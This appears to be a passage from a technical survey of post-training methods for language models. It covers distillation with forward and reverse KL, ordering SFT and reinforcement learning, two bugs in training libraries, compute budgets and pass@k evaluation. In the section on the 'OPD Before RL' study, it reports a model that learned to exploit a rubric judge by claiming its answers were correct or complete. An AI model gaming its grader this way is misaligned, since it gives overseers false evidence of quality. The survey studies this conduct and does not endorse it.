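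Long traces can make training unstable even with a good teacher. Li, Zuo and colleagues trained with limits of 500 to 15,000 tokens per trace. Limits of 3,000 and 7,000 worked best, while runs with 10,000 or 15,000 became unstable late in training. The instability started at the ends of traces and spread towards the beginning. In a separate test, they cut long student traces at various points and let the teacher finish them. The teacher was 37 points more accurate than the student when it took over after 1,000 tokens, but only 2 points more accurate after 16,000. The traces in this test all ran past 16,000 tokens, so they probably came from harder problems than average.

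A simple response is to cut samples short, which this method allows. For agents, *MiMo-V2.6* (2026) takes stored interactions and has the student write just one new turn from each point in them, so the student does not have to generate the preceding history. The teacher then scores that turn.

### New skills but not new facts

Whichever teacher is used, reverse KL provides little training signal for correct answers that the student rarely samples. If the student gives the right answer to a factual question a probability of one in 10,000, that answer appears about once in 10,000 samples, and in the rest the teacher can only penalize wrong answers.

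*On-Policy Distillation Teaches New Skills but Not New Knowledge* (Tang and Yang, 2026) measured the consequence with invented facts. Each fact was a random table that turned two digits into a third, so a model could learn it only by memorizing it. The students knew 20 tables and could apply them in sequence, using the result of each step in the next. One teacher knew five more tables. Another could solve branching problems, in which a model works out separate parts and then combines them.

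Averaged over four models, students of the branching teacher solved 79.1% of problems with structures that appeared in neither their own training nor the teacher's. Students of the teacher with extra facts answered only 13.1% of questions about the new tables. Switching from reverse to forward KL raised accuracy on these questions from 11% to 54% for Qwen3-4B and from 33% to 94% for Gemma-2-2B. Whether the student or the teacher wrote the text made almost no difference to factual recall, but the student's own text usually helped with branching problems.

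A test on real questions showed the same pattern, with smaller effects. After distillation from a teacher that correctly answered 84.6% of questions about events of 2026, the student's score fell from 11.3% to 9.6%. A mathematics teacher that scored 43.8% on recent competition problems raised its student's score from 17.4% to 23.9%, closing about a quarter of the gap between them. The evidence that facts fail to transfer is therefore much clearer than the evidence for how much reasoning improves.

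### What forward and reverse KL make of several teachers

The direction of the KL also determines how conflicting teachers combine. Di, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Off- vs On-Policy Distillation*, work out the student that minimizes the average divergence from teachers p₁, p₂ and so on, with weights w₁, w₂ and so on that sum to one:

forward KL: π = w₁ · p₁ + w₂ · p₂ + …

reverse KL: π = p₁^w₁ · p₂^w₂ · … / Z

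Forward KL gives a weighted arithmetic mean of the teachers' distributions, and reverse KL gives a weighted geometric mean, rescaled by Z. In the table's example, a question has ten possible answers, and an expert teacher with a weight of 0.9 gives the right answer 99% of the time. Each teacher spreads its remaining probability evenly over the wrong answers. The table shows the student's probability of the right answer for different second teachers.

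| Second teacher's probability of the right answer | Forward KL | Reverse KL |
|---|---|---|
| 10% (a pure guess) | 90.1% | 98.0% |
| One in a million | 89.1% | 94.0% |
| 10⁻²⁰ | 89.1% | 38.5% |

Reverse KL protects a confident expert's answer from a teacher that only guesses, which may help explain why on-policy methods often preserve earlier abilities. When the expert's confidence is below about 76%, forward KL does better even if the teacher only guesses. A teacher that gives the right answer almost no probability can override the expert under reverse KL, but under forward KL the expert's contribution of 0.9 × 99% remains.

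Long answers add another problem, because a geometric average of the teachers favours openings that many different continuations can follow. In Di and colleagues' example, the expert picks the right first token 99% of the time and then continues with near certainty, but after a wrong first token it picks at random. The second teacher picks at random throughout. The student's probability of the right first token falls from 98% for a one-token answer to about 85% at 40 tokens. By the same formula, the wrong first token becomes more likely than the right one at 68 tokens.

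These properties hold for an ideal student that minimizes the divergence perfectly. In MOPD only one teacher scores each question, so the theory applies most directly where the teachers' areas overlap. Di and colleagues also treat the starting model as a second teacher when training penalizes moving away from it, and this extends the argument to ordinary distillation.

### When offline distillation does as well

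Most comparisons of on- and off-policy distillation also change the KL direction. In *On-Policy or Off-Policy Learning?*, Piskorz, Berthon and van der Schaar (2026) varied the two separately. They computed the divergence over the whole vocabulary at every token, so they could use either direction on text from either the student or the teacher. They trained a 1-billion-parameter Llama student on medical, scientific and arithmetic reasoning, with an 8-billion-parameter teacher for each task.

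The best on-policy setting averaged 72% and the best off-policy setting 73%. Forward KL gave 71–73% at both learning rates, whoever wrote the text, while reverse KL ranged from 35% to 72%. The difference comes from the gradients. Under forward KL, as in SFT, the gradient on a token's score never exceeds 1 in size. Under reverse KL, it contains the logarithm of the ratio between the student's and teacher's probabilities, which can grow without limit when the student favours a token to which the teacher gives almost no probability. Reverse KL therefore depends much more on training with the student's own text.

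Off-policy distillation prepared students better for reinforcement learning on a harder version of the arithmetic task. Students trained on the teacher's text with forward KL started near 0% and finished highest. Students trained with reverse KL at the same low learning rate improved quickly and then collapsed. Before reinforcement learning, however, on-policy students were 10–15% more accurate on a harder version of the task. On-policy students trained with reverse KL also copied less of the teacher's style. When the teacher was instructed to reason in Spanish, they mostly kept to English, while students in all the other settings switched to Spanish.

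The teachers' traces in the main experiments averaged only 94 to 135 tokens, which leaves little room for errors to build up. On mathematics problems with traces of about 620 tokens, on-policy training with reverse KL scored highest, though each setting was run only once. The results give good reason to try the offline method first, since it takes less compute, when tasks are short or reinforcement learning will follow, but they don't show whether this holds for traces of 10,000 tokens.

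### A model as its own teacher

In self-distillation, the teacher is the same model with extra information in its prompt, such as a worked solution, a demonstration or an error message. The student sees only the question and writes an answer. The teacher scores each token, and training on those scores gradually moves the information from the prompt into the student's weights. This needs no stronger model, and the teacher's way of reasoning is bound to be close to the student's. Tang and Yang note that *Self-Distillation Enables Continual Learning* did add facts this way, which appears to conflict with their own result. The teacher gets its information differently in the two experiments, but nobody has yet shown whether that explains the conflict. Thinking Machines instead used an earlier version of the model as the teacher. After training on company documents, Qwen3-8B's score for following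 instructions had dropped from 85% to 79%. Distillation from the original Qwen3-8B on general chat requests brought the score back to 83%, and accuracy on questions about the documents rose from 36% to 41%.

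## Choosing methods and putting them in order

Each method depends on a different mix of teacher, verifier, starting model and hardware, so few teams can choose freely among them. A team can make much of the decision by listing which of these it already has.

### Matching the method to the resources

A team usually knows whether it has a teacher and a verifier, but it has to measure how often its starting model succeeds. *Motif 3* samples four to eight attempts at each candidate problem before reinforcement learning. That gives only a rough estimate for a single problem, because a model that solves it 10% of the time will fail all eight attempts 43% of the time. The average over a thousand problems is much more reliable and is enough to choose a row in the table below. "Rarely" here means less than about 5% of the time, so at most about a third of groups of eight attempts would contain a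 success.

| Teacher | Verifier | Starting model succeeds | Budget | Method | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text only | None | Rarely or never | Small | SFT on the teacher's traces | Works from a success rate of zero and needs no sampling from the student |
| Text only | Yes | Rarely or never | Medium or large | SFT, then GRPO | SFT produces the successes that GRPO compares |
| Token probabilities | None | Rarely or sometimes | Medium | SFT, then on-policy distillation | The teacher's scores replace reference answers |
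| Token probabilities | A judge with written criteria | Sometimes | Large | On-policy distillation, then reinforcement learning | The judge alone gives a sparse signal that a model can exploit |
| None | Yes | Often | Small | Rejection sampling or offline DPO on the model's own answers | One round of generation is enough |
| None | Yes | Often | Large | GRPO | The model can find better solutions than its first samples |
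| None | Yes | Rarely | Large | GRPO with worked examples in some prompts, or with easier problems | More groups contain a success |
| None | Yes | Never | Any | Solutions written by people, or more pre-training in the subject | No reward means no signal |
| Any | Yes | Nearly always | Any | Harder problems, or a reward for shorter answers | Most groups would be all right |
| None | None | Unknown | Any | Build a verifier or collect human solutions first | Nothing separates good traces from bad ones |

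A project often moves from one row to another. SFT can take a model from "never" to "often", after which GRPO becomes worthwhile.

### Why SFT usually comes first

Reinforcement learning needs successful attempts to compare with others, and imitation is an easy way to produce them. *TRACE* (2026) gives an example from a diagnostic task in which an agent must investigate a case and identify causes. A 35-billion-parameter Qwen3.5 model scored 0.159 before training, 0.434 after reinforcement learning alone, 0.637 after SFT alone, and 0.757 after SFT followed by reinforcement learning.

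Answer format explains part of the difference. The grading program could read only 68% of the answers from the model that skipped SFT, but all of the answers from the other two. If unreadable answers counted as wrong, that model was right in about 64% of its readable answers, close to the score of SFT alone. A short SFT stage might therefore have closed much of the gap just by teaching the answer format.

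With a weaker starting model, SFT is useful more for the ability it adds. Ding, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Expert Trajectory Utilization in LLM Post-training for Mathematical Reasoning*, trained Llama-3.2-3B, which initially averaged 2.1% on six mathematics benchmarks. Reinforcement learning alone raised the average to only 3.0%. SFT on 889,000 traces from DeepSeek-R1 raised it to 67.7%, and reinforcement learning then raised it to 70.4%.

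Reinforcement learning can still improve a model substantially after a large SFT stage. Mistral fine-tuned Mistral Medium 3 on about 1.3 million R1 traces and then ran reinforcement learning on its hardest problems. *Magistral* (2025) reports that the second stage added more than 10 points on AIME 2025 and 5 on LiveCodeBench, bringing the model level with R1.

### How long SFT should last

Ding and colleagues studied when to switch. They saved versions of Qwen2.5-7B at different points in SFT, ran reinforcement learning from each one, and estimated its ceiling with the same kind of S-shaped curve that Khatri and colleagues used. They split the ceiling into two parts:

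ceiling = score after SFT + room left for reinforcement learning

More SFT can raise the first part and shrink the second. To find the best balance, they tracked the model's loss on 199 held-out traces. If the lowest loss in a run is 0.50, their categories work out as follows:

| Point in the SFT run | Held-out loss | Effect of switching there |
|---|---|---|
| Still falling | Above 0.51 | Lower ceiling, because the model lacks a foundation |
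| Stable (within 2% of the minimum) | 0.50 to 0.51 | Highest ceiling on most datasets |
| Mild overfitting (2–10% above) | 0.51 to 0.55 | Sometimes acceptable, and best on one set of easy problems |
| Severe overfitting (10% or more above) | 0.55 and higher | Ceiling falls quickly |

On the full set of 889,000 traces, switching after 70 exaFLOPs of SFT gave a ceiling of 80.7, and switching after 698 gave 84.0. (An exaFLOP here is 10¹⁸ arithmetic operations.) The minimum loss is recognizable only after the loss has passed it or flattened out, so a team should save versions of the model during training and go back to one in the stable range.

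These ceilings are extrapolated from fitted curves. In a separate comparison with a simpler form of DAPO and fewer problems, SFT followed by reinforcement learning reached a highest measured score of 78.1. The result for Llama-3.2-3B doesn't depend on a fitted curve, and it supports the same conclusion. Switching in the stable range led to a best score of 70.4, while switching too early led to at most 65.5.

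The amount of data mattered more than its difficulty. The table shows Llama's scores after SFT and after up to 200 further steps of reinforcement learning:

| SFT data | After SFT | After reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 selected traces | 24.2 | 25.0 |
| 102,000 easy traces | 52.4 | 53.9 |
| 102,000 hard traces | 55.6 | 56.4 |
| 889,000 traces | 67.7 | 70.4 |

Increasing the number of traces from 1,000 to 102,000 more than doubled the final score, while replacing easy traces with hard ones added 2.5 points. The claim from some earlier projects that a thousand excellent traces are enough looked more plausible with Qwen2.5-7B. SFT on 1,000 traces raised its score to 74.1 with about a thirtieth of the compute needed to reach that score with 102,000. But the score then stopped rising, while SFT on the full set raised it to 77.3.

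The lowest held-out loss was also a good guide to which dataset would give the best final model, with a correlation of −0.92 for Qwen and −0.96 for Llama. Training loss was misleading in the temperature experiment described earlier because each run was measured against its own data, whereas Ding and colleagues measured every run on the same held-out traces. But those traces all came from R1, so the comparison may not be fair to data from a teacher with a different style.

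### A better SFT score can lead to a worse model

The Qwen runs show why the score after SFT is a poor basis for choosing between datasets. Versions trained on 1,000, 102,000 and 889,000 traces all passed through a score of about 74, but the room left for reinforcement learning to improve the score differed. On average, it was 7.3 points after SFT on the largest set, 4.9 on the smallest and 3.6 on the middle one. Because the room did not grow steadily with the amount of data, the advantage of the largest set may not come from size alone. Ding and colleagues also cite Kang and colleagues' warning that overfitted models can have high SFT scores and then fail to improve.

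A later study found an outright reversal. Wang, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *OPD Before RL*, worked on health and science questions, for which no program can check the answer. A judge model scored each answer against a rubric, which is a weighted list of criteria such as including a necessary medical caution. The researchers prepared some models with SFT on answers from a teacher that could see the rubric. They prepared others with on-policy distillation from the same teacher, which again saw the rubric while the student did not. GRPO on the judge's score followed. These are the results on held-out questions from HealthBench, a set of medical conversations:

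| Training | Qwen2.5-3B | Qwen2.5-7B | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning only | 0.567 | 0.583 | 0.602 |
| SFT | 0.527 | 0.513 | 0.471 |
| SFT, then reinforcement learning | 0.612 | 0.607 | 0.526 |
| On-policy distillation | 0.495 | 0.582 | 0.501 |
| On-policy distillation, then reinforcement learning | 0.632 | 0.673 | 0.634 |

For Qwen2.5-3B, SFT gave the better score before reinforcement learning but the worse score after it. For Llama, starting with SFT was worse than skipping it. Longer SFT also lowered the final scores of the two larger models, which seems to contradict the advice to train until the loss is stable.

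The studies' different starting points probably explain some of their disagreement. Wang and colleagues began with instruction-tuned models that could already answer the questions, and had 4,500 training prompts for HealthBench. Ding and colleagues began with base models that needed the traces much more, and had up to 889,000 traces. Many passes through a small dataset can also overfit a model, which both groups would expect to cause trouble. Wang and colleagues found lower entropy after SFT, so reinforcement learning may have had less variety to select from, though they caution that entropy alone does not explain the gap.

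SFT also made the models more likely to exploit the judge. On one set of science questions, a search flagged 75.2% of answers from the model trained with SFT and 600 steps of reinforcement learning for claiming to be correct or complete, compared with 1.7% from the model trained with on-policy distillation and reinforcement learning. When the researchers told the judge to give no credit for such claims, the first model's score fell from 0.830 to 0.404 and the second's from 0.894 to 0.889. The claims may have originated in the SFT traces, which came from a teacher that was trying to satisfy the rubric.

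A team with the resources should therefore run reinforcement learning from two or three SFT checkpoints before committing to one. Each trial should be long enough to show whether the gains are flattening, since some of the overtrained models improved at first but levelled off early.

### Blending imitation with reinforcement learning

Running SFT first means deciding in advance how much imitation the model needs. Several research groups have tried to avoid that decision by using a teacher's traces during reinforcement learning. Their best argument is that GRPO gets no signal from problems the model never solves, but a single correct demonstration would show the model what a solution looks like.

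For each problem, LUFFY groups seven samples from the model with one trace from the teacher and compares all eight rewards. If the model's samples are all wrong and the teacher's trace is right, the average reward is 0.125. Before any scaling, the teacher's trace gets an advantage of +0.875 and each of the model's samples gets −0.125, so the problem now contributes to training.

The difficulty is that the model may find the teacher's tokens very unlikely. If the objective simply uses a token's probability π, the push on its log-probability is proportional to π, and a token at 0.9 gets 90 times the push of a token at 0.01. The model would mostly learn what it already knows. LUFFY replaces π with

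f(π) = π / (π + λ)

which changes the push to λπ / (π + λ)². With λ at 0.1, the token at 0.9 gets a push of 0.090 and the token at 0.01 gets 0.083, so the two count almost equally.

HPT uses a simpler rule, applying SFT to the teacher's trace if every sample for a problem fails and GRPO otherwise. In principle, this limits imitation to problems where the model needs it, and the share of SFT falls automatically as the model improves.

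Other variants differ mainly in how they combine the two signals. ReLIFT alternates between reinforcement learning and SFT, collecting unsolved problems for the SFT phases. Prefix-RFT gives the model the opening of a teacher's solution and has it write the rest. SRFT sums an imitation loss and a reinforcement learning loss in every batch and adjusts their weights according to entropy. The papers on these methods reported better results than SFT followed by reinforcement learning.

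### Two software faults and a corrected comparison

In *SFT-then-RL Outperforms Mixed-Policy Methods for LLM Reasoning*, Limozin, Durech and colleagues (April 2026) showed that the SFT results in many of these comparisons were too low and traced the problem to two faults in widely used training software.

The more serious bug was in DeepSpeed, a library for training on many processors. When a batch is too large for a GPU's memory, the software splits it into micro-batches and adds up their gradients before updating the model. With one option that saves memory by moving the optimizer to the CPU, only the first micro-batch's gradients reached the optimizer. With eight equal micro-batches, each update would reflect an eighth of the data. The run gave no error message. The bug entered DeepSpeed in September 2024 and also affected tools that relied on the library, including TRL, OpenRLHF and Llama-Factory.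 DeepSpeed has since adopted the researchers' fix.

The second fault was that OpenRLHF averaged the loss within each mini-batch and then averaged those averages. If one mini-batch contains 2,000 tokens and another contains 8,000, each token in the smaller one counts four times as much as each token in the larger one. The correct method divides the total loss by the total number of tokens.

Limozin and colleagues tested how fixing the two faults changed SFT's scores on Qwen2.5-Math-7B, using five mathematics tests and one general test. The average score was 48.3 with both faults, 49.1 with only the averaging fixed, 53.4 with only the optimizer fixed, and 54.0 with both fixed. SFT in a separate program, verl, scored 53.8. The blended methods ran on verl and avoided the optimizer fault, so that fault lowered only the SFT scores they were compared with.

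They then compared SFT followed by GRPO with five blended methods. All of them used the same base model and the same 46,000 problems with R1 traces. The researchers reran LUFFY and ReLIFT themselves and took the other scores from the methods' original papers.

| Method | Qwen2.5-Math-7B, six mathematics tests | Qwen2.5-Math-7B, three other tests | Llama-3.1-8B, five mathematics tests |
|---|---|---|---|
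| SFT | 52.2 | 52.4 | 33.9 |
| SFT, then GRPO | 57.0 | 59.9 | 43.7 |
| LUFFY | 46.3 | 58.0 | 14.4 |
| ReLIFT | 48.8 | 56.2 | 15.6 |
| Prefix-RFT | 51.8 | 58.4 | 17.0 |
| HPT | 52.7 | 59.0 | 21.5 |
| SRFT | 53.2 | 62.5 | 16.2 |

In mathematics, the two-stage method beat the best blended method by 3.8 points on Qwen and by 22.2 points on Llama. On Llama, even SFT alone beat the best blended method by 12.4 points. SRFT still led by 2.6 points on the three tests outside mathematics, which cover science and general knowledge.

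SRFT's reported advantage over SFT had a different cause, since its SFT baseline used one-tenth the learning rate that the other projects used. When the baseline used the higher rate, SRFT's lead on a slightly different set of tests shrank from 7.6 points to 2.1.

The Llama results also show a weakness in blended training. When Llama began reinforcement learning after SFT, about 60% of its samples earned a reward. With LUFFY and ReLIFT, that share started near zero and stayed below 30% for all 500 steps. However, LUFFY used only 64,000 teacher traces over those steps, counting repeats, while three passes of SFT used 138,000. The gap may come partly from the number of teacher traces used, not only from the order of training.

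The size of the gap is uncertain for other reasons too. Limozin and colleagues ran LUFFY and ReLIFT only once each, and their LUFFY score on Qwen was 3.8 points below the 50.1 its developers reported, though even 50.1 is below the SFT score. They could not confirm the exact SFT setup behind ReLIFT or HPT. They also trained only on mathematics and only with models of 7 and 8 billion parameters.

The comparison doesn't include a blended method as a second stage after proper SFT. Ding and colleagues tried this on Qwen2.5-7B, where ordinary DAPO gave the best results and SRFT training did not stabilize. They also found that HPT (which they call UPT) did very well on Qwen2.5-Math-7B but worse than plain GRPO on the general-purpose Qwen2.5-7B. However, average accuracy can hide progress on the hardest problems, so a blended stage could still help with those that remain unsolved after SFT. A fair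 test would select those problems and compare the blended stage with more SFT on the same demonstrations.

### Working out a budget

The settings in Limozin and colleagues' experiments show how the two stages compare in cost. Their SFT stage made three passes through 46,000 traces with an average of about 4,200 tokens:

46,000 × 4,200 × 3 ≈ 580 million tokens processed

Each GRPO step used 128 problems with eight samples each. Their calculation assumes that samples are also 4,200 tokens long on average, so 500 steps require

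500 × 128 × 8 × 4,200 ≈ 2.15 billion tokens generated

GRPO therefore generates about 3.7 times as many tokens as SFT processes, and the model must process the generated tokens again to learn from them. By the usual estimate, generating a token takes 2 operations per parameter and training on it takes 6, so a GRPO token costs 8 and an SFT token costs 6. For a model with 7 billion parameters, this gives:

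| Stage | Traces processed | Tokens | Compute in exaFLOPs | Mathematics score on Qwen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFT, three passes | 138,000 | 580 million | 24 | 52.2 |
| Then 50 GRPO steps | 51,200 | 215 million | 12 | 55.6 |
| Or 500 GRPO steps | 512,000 | 2.15 billion | 120 | 57.0 |

The short run used a learning rate five times as high and got about 70% of the long run's gain with a tenth of its compute. Together, SFT and the short run used 36 exaFLOPs, compared with 67 for LUFFY and 88 for ReLIFT. The claim that SFT followed by GRPO takes less compute than the blended methods is true only of this short version. By the same formula, the 500-step version takes about 145 exaFLOPs, more than twice as much as LUFFY.

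These figures leave out the compute needed to generate the traces with R1 and to run the verifier during GRPO. R1 uses about 37 billion parameters for each token, so writing one trace for each of the 46,000 problems would take about 14 exaFLOPs, and more if many attempts were wrong. The methods are likely to differ more in time than in compute, because generation is slow.

A small team could reasonably start with SFT and 50 steps of GRPO, then continue only if held-out accuracy is still rising. It may also have reason to use more compute for SFT, since the best SFT stage in Ding and colleagues' experiments used about 29 times as much compute as this one, on 19 times as many traces.

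### The recipe of DeepSeek-R1 and its successors

Developers of the largest open models use the same components, but many now train several specialist models and combine them. *Frontier Post-Training Recipe Survey* (Lambert and Timbers, 2026) gives three reasons for this change: training on mathematics, code and agent tasks in one run eventually improves some at the expense of others, separate teams can work on specialists in parallel, and on-policy distillation has become better understood. *Motif 3* adds a practical reason. Its 13 kinds of verifier differ in speed and in how much their rewards vary, so the developers grouped them into six separate GRPO runs.

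| Model | Stages in order |
|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 (2025) | SFT on a first set of traces (offline); reinforcement learning on reasoning (online); SFT on about 800,000 examples, mostly filtered samples from the model (offline); reinforcement learning on reasoning and general tasks (online) |
| DeepSeek-V4 (2026) | SFT for each specialist (offline); GRPO for each specialist (online); distillation from more than ten specialists (online) |
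| Kimi K3 (2026) | SFT (offline); reinforcement learning for nine specialists (online); distillation from the specialists (online) |
| Nemotron 3 Ultra (2026) | Two stages of SFT (offline); reinforcement learning with verifiers (online); a warm-up round of distillation (online); distillation from specialist teachers, repeated (online) |
| GLM-5 (2026) | SFT (offline); reinforcement learning on reasoning, then agent tasks, then general tasks (online); distillation from earlier versions of the model (online) |
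| MAI-Thinking-1 (2026) | Reinforcement learning for three specialists (online); SFT on the specialists' traces (offline); more reinforcement learning (online) |

The developers' own reports, *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) and *Nemotron 3 Ultra* (2026), give the order for those two models. Moonshot AI's abstract for *Kimi K3* (2026) confirms reinforcement learning on general, agent and coding tasks at several levels of reasoning effort, but the full sequence comes from study notes by Diogenes / Oratis, also titled *Kimi K3*. The order for GLM-5 and MAI-Thinking-1 comes from Lambert and Timbers, so the details of those two are less certain. Hugging Face also describes GLM-5's last stage, which recovers abilities that weakened during successive rounds of reinforcement learning.

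DeepSeek has changed how it combines offline and online training. R1's training used offline SFT to carry the results of one online stage into the next. For DeepSeek-V3.2, according to Lambert and Timbers, DeepSeek trained six specialists, combined them with SFT, and finished with GRPO on a mixture of tasks. *DeepSeek-V4* replaces that mixed stage entirely with on-policy distillation, so a step that was once offline now uses the student's own samples. It also compares the student's and teacher's probabilities for every token in the vocabulary. Using only the token the student sampled takes less compute, but it gave noisy gradients and often made training unstable.

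MAI-Thinking-1 departs from the usual order by putting SFT after reinforcement learning. Its specialists go straight from pre-training and a further stage of selected data to reinforcement learning, and SFT then combines them. Microsoft AI's *Introducing MAI Thinking 1* explains that the company avoided distillation from other developers' models because an imitator is tied to its teacher's design choices and adapts poorly to new situations. The company evidently doesn't object to imitating its own specialists. A company with enough verified problems and compute can start this way, but a small team without a teacher could wait a very long time for the first successes.

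SFT can also come last. For three of the six models in *K2-Horizon* (2026), the developers merged models trained with reinforcement learning, then ran SFT on traces written mainly by DeepSeek-V4-Flash and Kimi K3. They did not filter the traces for correctness during most of that stage. Two other models in the family were trained with SFT but no reinforcement learning. By contrast, *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a short SFT phase that mainly teaches response formats and tool-call syntax, followed by large-scale reinforcement learning for each of two specialists and distillation into one model.

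Published recipes show which sequences can work at scale, but not which order is best, because the models also differ in size, data and compute. The controlled comparison of MOPD with reinforcement learning on mixed domains found only a modest difference in accuracy, so MOPD may owe much of its popularity to its convenience for large organizations. A team working in one domain has no specialist models to combine, so it can skip the final distillation.

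Developers who use distillation need to watch when to stop. *Nemotron 3.5 Super and Lightning* (2026) reports that while Super was being distilled, some benchmark scores peaked within a few steps and then fell while others were still improving. The developers distilled four specialists and gave 10% of the mixture to a "self-anchor", which presumably helps the student keep what it could already do. The smaller Lightning model had no distillation stage.

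## Checking whether the model reasons better

A model that scores higher after training may have become more reliable on problems it could already solve occasionally, or it may now solve problems it couldn't solve before. Either improvement helps someone who reads only the model's first answer. The difference matters more to people who can generate many answers and check them all, for instance by running tests on code. It also matters to developers who plan more reinforcement learning, because problems the model never solves provide no training signal.

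### Measuring the range of solvable problems

Researchers separate the two kinds of gain by measuring pass@k, the chance that at least one of k attempts at a problem is right, averaged over all problems in a test. Pass@1 is ordinary accuracy. When k is large, pass@k approximates the share of problems the model can solve at all.

Drawing exactly k answers per problem gives a noisy estimate. Researchers usually draw a larger number n, count the c right ones, and calculate

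pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k answers from n. The fraction is the share of those choices that contain no right answer. If two of ten answers are right and k is 5, then 56 of the 252 possible choices contain no right answer, and the estimate is 78%.

When the success rate p is known, pass@k is 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ. Suppose a test has two problems. The base model solves them 20% and 1% of the time, and the trained model solves them 90% and 0% of the time.

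| Attempts (k) | Base model | Trained model |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10.5% | 45.0% |
| 8 | 45.5% | 50.0% |
| 16 | 56.0% | 50.0% |
| 64 | 73.7% | 50.0% |
| 256 | 96.2% | 50.0% |

Training has more than quadrupled accuracy, but the model has lost the second problem. The base model overtakes it at 11 attempts.

A high pass@256 is weak evidence of reliability. *Beyond Pass@k* (2025) shows that pass@k is a weighted average of Cover@τ, the share of problems a model solves with a success rate of at least τ. At k = 256, half the weight falls on values of τ below 0.3%. In the example, the base model covers both problems at τ = 0.5% and neither at τ = 50%, while the trained model covers one problem at both thresholds.

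### Base models that overtake their trained versions

*Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Yue, Chen and colleagues, 2025) found the same crossover in real models. It compared Qwen2.5 and Llama 3.1 base models with versions trained by online reinforcement learning, sampling up to 1,024 answers per problem. The trained versions did better with one attempt, but the base models passed them on every mathematics benchmark as k, the number of attempts, rose into the tens or hundreds. On Minerva, a set of mathematics and physics questions, a 32-billion-parameter base model scored about 9 points higher than its trained version at k = 128. Tests on code and on problems with images gave similar results.

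The researchers also followed one training run in detail. They trained Qwen2.5-7B with GRPO on 2,000 problems from Omni-MATH, an olympiad-level collection, and tested it on 821 others.

| Training steps | Pass@1, training problems | Pass@256, training problems | Pass@1, held-out problems | Pass@256, held-out problems |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9.9 | 67.2 | 10.2 | 69.1 |
| 150 | 26.1 | 66.3 | 25.1 | 68.3 |
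| 300 | 33.6 | 65.3 | 27.1 | 66.6 |
| 450 | 42.5 | 64.3 | 28.3 | 63.9 |

In the first 150 steps, held-out accuracy more than doubled and the range of solvable problems barely changed. The range narrowed mostly after that, while accuracy rose another 16 points on the training problems but only 3 on held-out problems. Overfitting to a small set of problems may have contributed, but it can't fully explain the narrowing, because the range also shrank on the training problems. Some algorithms did not narrow the range. PPO and two of the five others tested matched or slightly exceeded the base model's pass@256 on held-out problems.

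Individual problems show the same pattern, with the trained models solving almost none that their starting models had not. On AIME 2024, the 7-billion-parameter base model solved 23 of 30 problems at least once. Its trained version solved 19 of those 23 and no others. In a sample of programming problems, the starting model solved 23 and the trained model solved 20, including one that the starting model had not. *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) examined 29 school word problems that a small Qwen model, always choosing the most likely token, got right only after training. With random sampling, the untrained model solved all 29 within 64 attempts and was right 23.5% of the time on average.

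Distillation had a different effect. DeepSeek's distilled 7-billion-parameter model stayed well above its own base model across the pass@k curve, so the teacher's traces apparently added solutions that the base model hardly ever sampled. The teacher was much stronger, however, and the comparison doesn't show that imitation would widen the range of solutions without such a teacher.

Even if reinforcement learning only made known solutions more likely, it could still improve accuracy substantially. The base model in the table could solve 69% of the held-out problems within 256 attempts, whereas the trained model solved 28% on the first attempt. Closing that gap would add about 40 points of first-attempt accuracy without making any new problems solvable.

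### How training changes the variety of solutions

Training makes the model's outputs less varied, which helps explain the crossover. When Yue and colleagues raised the trained model's temperature until its entropy matched the base model's, its pass@k improved slightly but remained below the base model's.

Matsutani, Takashiro and colleagues (2026) counted the different solutions directly in *RL Squeezes, SFT Expands*. They drew 256 answers per problem from four related models, separated the correct answers from the incorrect ones, and grouped answers whose wording overlapped strongly. The table gives the average number of groups per problem for models with 1.5 billion parameters.

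| Model | AIME 2024, right | AIME 2024, wrong | AIME 2025, right | AIME 2025, wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base | 4.4 | 88.2 | 4.4 | 97.1 |
| Reinforcement learning | 3.3 | 46.1 | 2.3 | 41.1 |
| SFT on R1's traces | 22.2 | 82.2 | 14.4 | 67.2 |
| SFT, then reinforcement learning | 22.5 | 22.6 | 7.0 | 16.5 |

SFT greatly increased the number of distinct correct solutions, and reinforcement learning removed many incorrect ones. This supports the usual order of SFT followed by reinforcement learning. Reinforcement learning usually reduced the number of distinct correct solutions too, as one would expect if it narrows the range of solutions the model produces.

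Some of these changes follow from accuracy alone, since a model that makes fewer mistakes has fewer wrong answers to group. The second row is therefore the most informative, because the model gave more right answers than the base model, yet they fell into fewer groups. But the grouping is based on shared strings of characters, so two wordings of one idea can count as different solutions.

The researchers also split the traces into sentences and sorted similar sentences into 2,000 groups, each representing a kind of reasoning step. They then ranked the groups by how often the model used them. Compared with before training, usage fell off about 2.5 times as steeply down the ranking after reinforcement learning and about a third as steeply after SFT. This means reinforcement learning concentrated the reasoning in fewer kinds of step, while SFT spread it over more.

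### Could the base model be guessing?

Large values of k give a model many chances to guess. AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so a program that picks numbers at random has a 64% chance of guessing the right answer at least once in 1,024 attempts. *Transformation-Augmented GRPO for Enhancing Exploration in Reasoning of Large Language Models* (2026) recommends keeping k between 2 and 32 for this reason. But a small k can miss the rare solutions under debate. At k = 32, a problem that the model solves 1% of the time has only a 28% chance of counting as solved.

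Yue and colleagues checked for guessing by reading traces. On GSM8K problems that each model solved less than 5% of the time, the base model had at least one sound trace for 24 of 25 problems, and the trained model for 23 of 25. On AIME 2024, they removed problems that a model could occasionally answer without reasoning. The base model had a sound trace for five of the six remaining hard problems, leaving out one unclear case, and the trained model for four of six. These small samples show no sign that the base model guessed more. The results on code are stronger evidence, because a program is very unlikely to pass a full set of tests by luck.

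*Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs* (Wen, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reached the opposite conclusion with a larger, automated check. Its measure, CoT-Pass@k, counts an attempt only if the answer is right and a judge model approves the reasoning. The paper compared Qwen2.5-32B with the version trained with DAPO. The base model caught up on ordinary pass@k, but the trained model scored higher on CoT-Pass@k on AIME 2024 and AIME 2025 at every k up to 1,024. Its advantage was less apparent on two easier benchmarks, and it showed no improvement on Minerva.

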